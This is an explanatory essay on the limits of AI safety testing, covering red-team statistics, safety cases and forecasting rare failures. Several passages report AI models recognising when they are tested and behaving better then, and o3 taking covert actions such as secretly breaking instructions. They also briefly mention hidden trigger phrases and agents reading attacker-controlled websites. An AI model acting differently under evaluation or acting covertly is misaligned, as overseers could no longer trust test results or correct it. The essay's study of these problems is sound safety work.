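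Words such as "harmful" and "truthful" have no formal definition. A precise rule is easy to write but can be useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of counting a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Applying a more sensible rule soon requires information that is not in the text. For example, an explanation of weaknesses in a country's defences against disease could help a health official or an attacker. Even an experienced doctor can find it difficult to judge whether a particular drug is right for an elderly patient with several illnesses.

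Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests should measure what people can do with a model rather than the model's output. Testers usually stop once a model has produced harmful text, without asking what a person could do with it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing how well people perform a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If people score 10% without the model and 50% with it, the "uplift" is 5. Uplift is closer to what most people mean by harm, but measuring it requires experiments with people, and no verifier can calculate it from a model's parameters.

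The set of inputs is no easier to define. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse a request however the user words it. If ten words in the request each have three synonyms, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions before anyone changes the grammar. The number of changed tokens also doesn't show how much the meaning has changed, since a translation can replace every token and keep the meaning, while adding the word "not" reverses it. A small box around the numbers that represent one sentence will therefore leave out most rewordings and may include points that match no sentence. Tighter bounds from tools such as ZonoGPT would not change what the box contains.

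The model's outputs also become its later inputs. To write a 500-token reply, a program runs the network 500 times and adds each new token to the text before the next run. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line, may also take input from a website that somebody else controls. A verifier then needs either a model of everything the website might return or a proof that holds for any text, including an attacker's.

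As with the drug-dosing controller, it is often easier to guarantee something about the surrounding system than about the model itself. Developers can run an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can't reach the internet or change important files. If the sandbox works, these restrictions hold whatever the model writes. Bengio and colleagues consider sandboxing effective but note that it prevents the agent from doing tasks that require direct access to the outside world.

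### What a clean safety test is worth

Developers therefore still rely on tests. They collect prompts that might elicit harmful replies, run the model on them and count the failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates how much a result with no failures should change anyone's mind.

A model that gives a harmful reply to 1% of prompts of some kind will pass a test of 299 independent prompts just under 5% of the time, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Kaur calls this false certification. AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to keep the chance of such a pass well below 5%. But a model that gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

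Safety reports often claim that a new model is better than an old one, for example that it fails half as often. To test such a claim, Kaur compares two hypotheses, a higher harm rate p₁ and a lower one p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean test of n independent prompts it is

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

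A ratio of 1 provides no evidence, because the result is equally likely at either rate. The smaller the ratio, the more strongly a clean test supports the lower rate. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes them 77% of the time, so the ratio is 0.77. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%, which gives little reason to release the model.

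The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. Even a single harmful reply would favour the lower rate, since a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five harmful replies in 520. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

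For rare failures, the required number of prompts soon becomes impractical. If a tester can afford at most N prompts and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, the test can do this only for harm rates above roughly

−ln τ / (N · (1 − r))

where r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. Take a budget of 100,000 prompts, a lower rate that is half the higher one (r = 0.5), and the modest aim of halving the odds (τ = 0.5). The boundary is then about 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, even 100,000 clean results leave the tester more than half as worried as before.

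The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds must then fall by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

The boundary depends on the comparison the tester chooses. If the alternative is a model that almost never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, the required number of prompts falls by about half. Any test with no failures also gives an upper limit on the harm rate, which for 520 prompts is 0.57% at 95% confidence. Neither point helps much with a failure that occurs once in a million prompts. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and a security firm might benefit if developers decided they needed more elaborate testing,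 but the calculation is elementary and anyone can repeat it.

### Better tests instead of more tests

A red team is a group of safety testers that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. It can adjust its approach as it learns about the model instead of using a fixed list of prompts. A skilled team may find in a day what a million ordinary prompts would miss, so the number of prompts can be a poor measure of its work.

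Kaur's formula also covers red teams if p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the team breaks an unsafe model and an acceptable one. If a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence if unsafe models fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000.

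But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of only 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Five separate failures would then provide less evidence than one failure by the first team. If the team breaks both kinds equally often, the result is no evidence of which kind it faced. So a high attack success rate is not enough to make a red team useful for certifying models, although each successful attack still reveals a weakness the developer can try to fix.

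These success rates are illustrations, not measurements. A developer can estimate the first rate by letting the team attack a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A team that makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has completed only one trial. A second independent trial requires other people, or at least a fresh start.

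Bengio and colleagues add that a red team's failure to find a problem doesn't mean the risk is low, especially when the team had little time or limited access to the model. The results also vary with the team's members, instructions and tools.

### Tests that the model can recognise

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. If a model handles one prompt in a family correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so they add little evidence. For families of m prompts with correlation ρ, statisticians divide the number of prompts by

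1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. Repeated replies to one prompt cause a similar problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't tell what share of the 1,640 replies was harmful.

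The test prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur compared two standard benchmarks against 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and the benchmarks might be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

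Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens the calculation more seriously because it can affect every trial in the same way. A model might give harmful replies to 1% of prompts in ordinary use, but recognise nine in ten test prompts and always behave well on those. Its harm rate during testing would be 0.1%, and it would pass the 299-prompt test 74% of the time instead of 5%. If it recognised every test prompt, no number of clean results would provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

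In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained the model o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, before it acted. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments that varied how often it did so showed that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

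In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety testing, reported that Apollo Research had decided not to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial new experiments. The decision was sensible, because a clean result would have looked reassuring without providing much evidence. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go unnoticed before release.

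Evaluation awareness is a form of distribution shift. Test prompts and real ones differ in some detectable way, and the model's behaviour depends on the difference. The usual remedy is to make the test more realistic. That may work for a while, but more capable models will probably detect smaller differences. A proof would not have this weakness, because it would cover every input in the stated set, whether from a tester or a customer.

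### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply was even if the model never gave it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities to predict failures across many more queries than they had tested.

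For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted reply. Most prompts have tiny probabilities, but as the number of prompts grows, so does the largest probability among them. Statisticians use extreme-value theory to study such maxima, for instance to estimate the height of the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. Jones and colleagues apply it to the quantity

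−ln(−ln p)

and find that its largest value rises roughly in a straight line as the number of prompts is multiplied by ten again and again.

For example, suppose the largest probability of a harmful reply to any one prompt is 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the largest probability will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts, 1 in 60 among 100,000 and 1 in 15 among a million. A developer who saw no harmful reply in a test of 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that a release to millions of users would produce some.

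In their experiments, they could forecast several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Forecasting has an advantage over counting failures, because the clean tests in Kaur's analysis do not record near misses. It also differs from Butler and Finelli's attempt to extrapolate from a series of bug repairs, because it applies to one fixed model.

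The straight line is an assumption that can fail. The million later prompts must come from the same source as the first thousand, so the forecast does not cover an attacker who looks for the worst prompt. It also misses failures whose cause is absent from the test, such as a hidden trigger phrase that none of the first thousand prompts contains. If the model recognises tests, the measured probabilities may all be too low, and extending the line would carry that error into the forecast. Such forecasts seem most useful for estimating how often ordinary users will meet a known type of failure.

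### Arguments that combine the evidence

Since no single test is sufficient, some developers and researchers have turned to safety cases. Bengio and colleagues describe these as organised, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards would stop most misuse if it had the ability, and that monitoring would catch the rest. Reviewers can then examine each claim and ask what would happen if it were false.

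This format improves on a list of test scores because the developer has to state why the scores matter, but it doesn't supply evidence that the tests failed to provide. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, whereas makers of other safety-critical systems often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but these typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk. Outsiders also have no established way to check a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

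Bengio and colleagues describe layered safeguards as a way to manage this uncertainty. A developer can combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests with separate filters for its inputs and outputs. But the layers may share a weakness, as Knight and Leveson found for separately written programs. Multiplying the layers' failure rates can then make the combination look far safer than it is.

The same difficulty affects the evidence in a safety case. Evaluation awareness could weaken both a clean benchmark result and an unsuccessful red team, so these two and a reassuring set of monitoring records may not be three separate reasons for confidence. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could contribute and rejecting any safety case that claims more confidence than its evidence can support. Nobody has yet worked out how to add up those contributions across different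 kinds of evidence.
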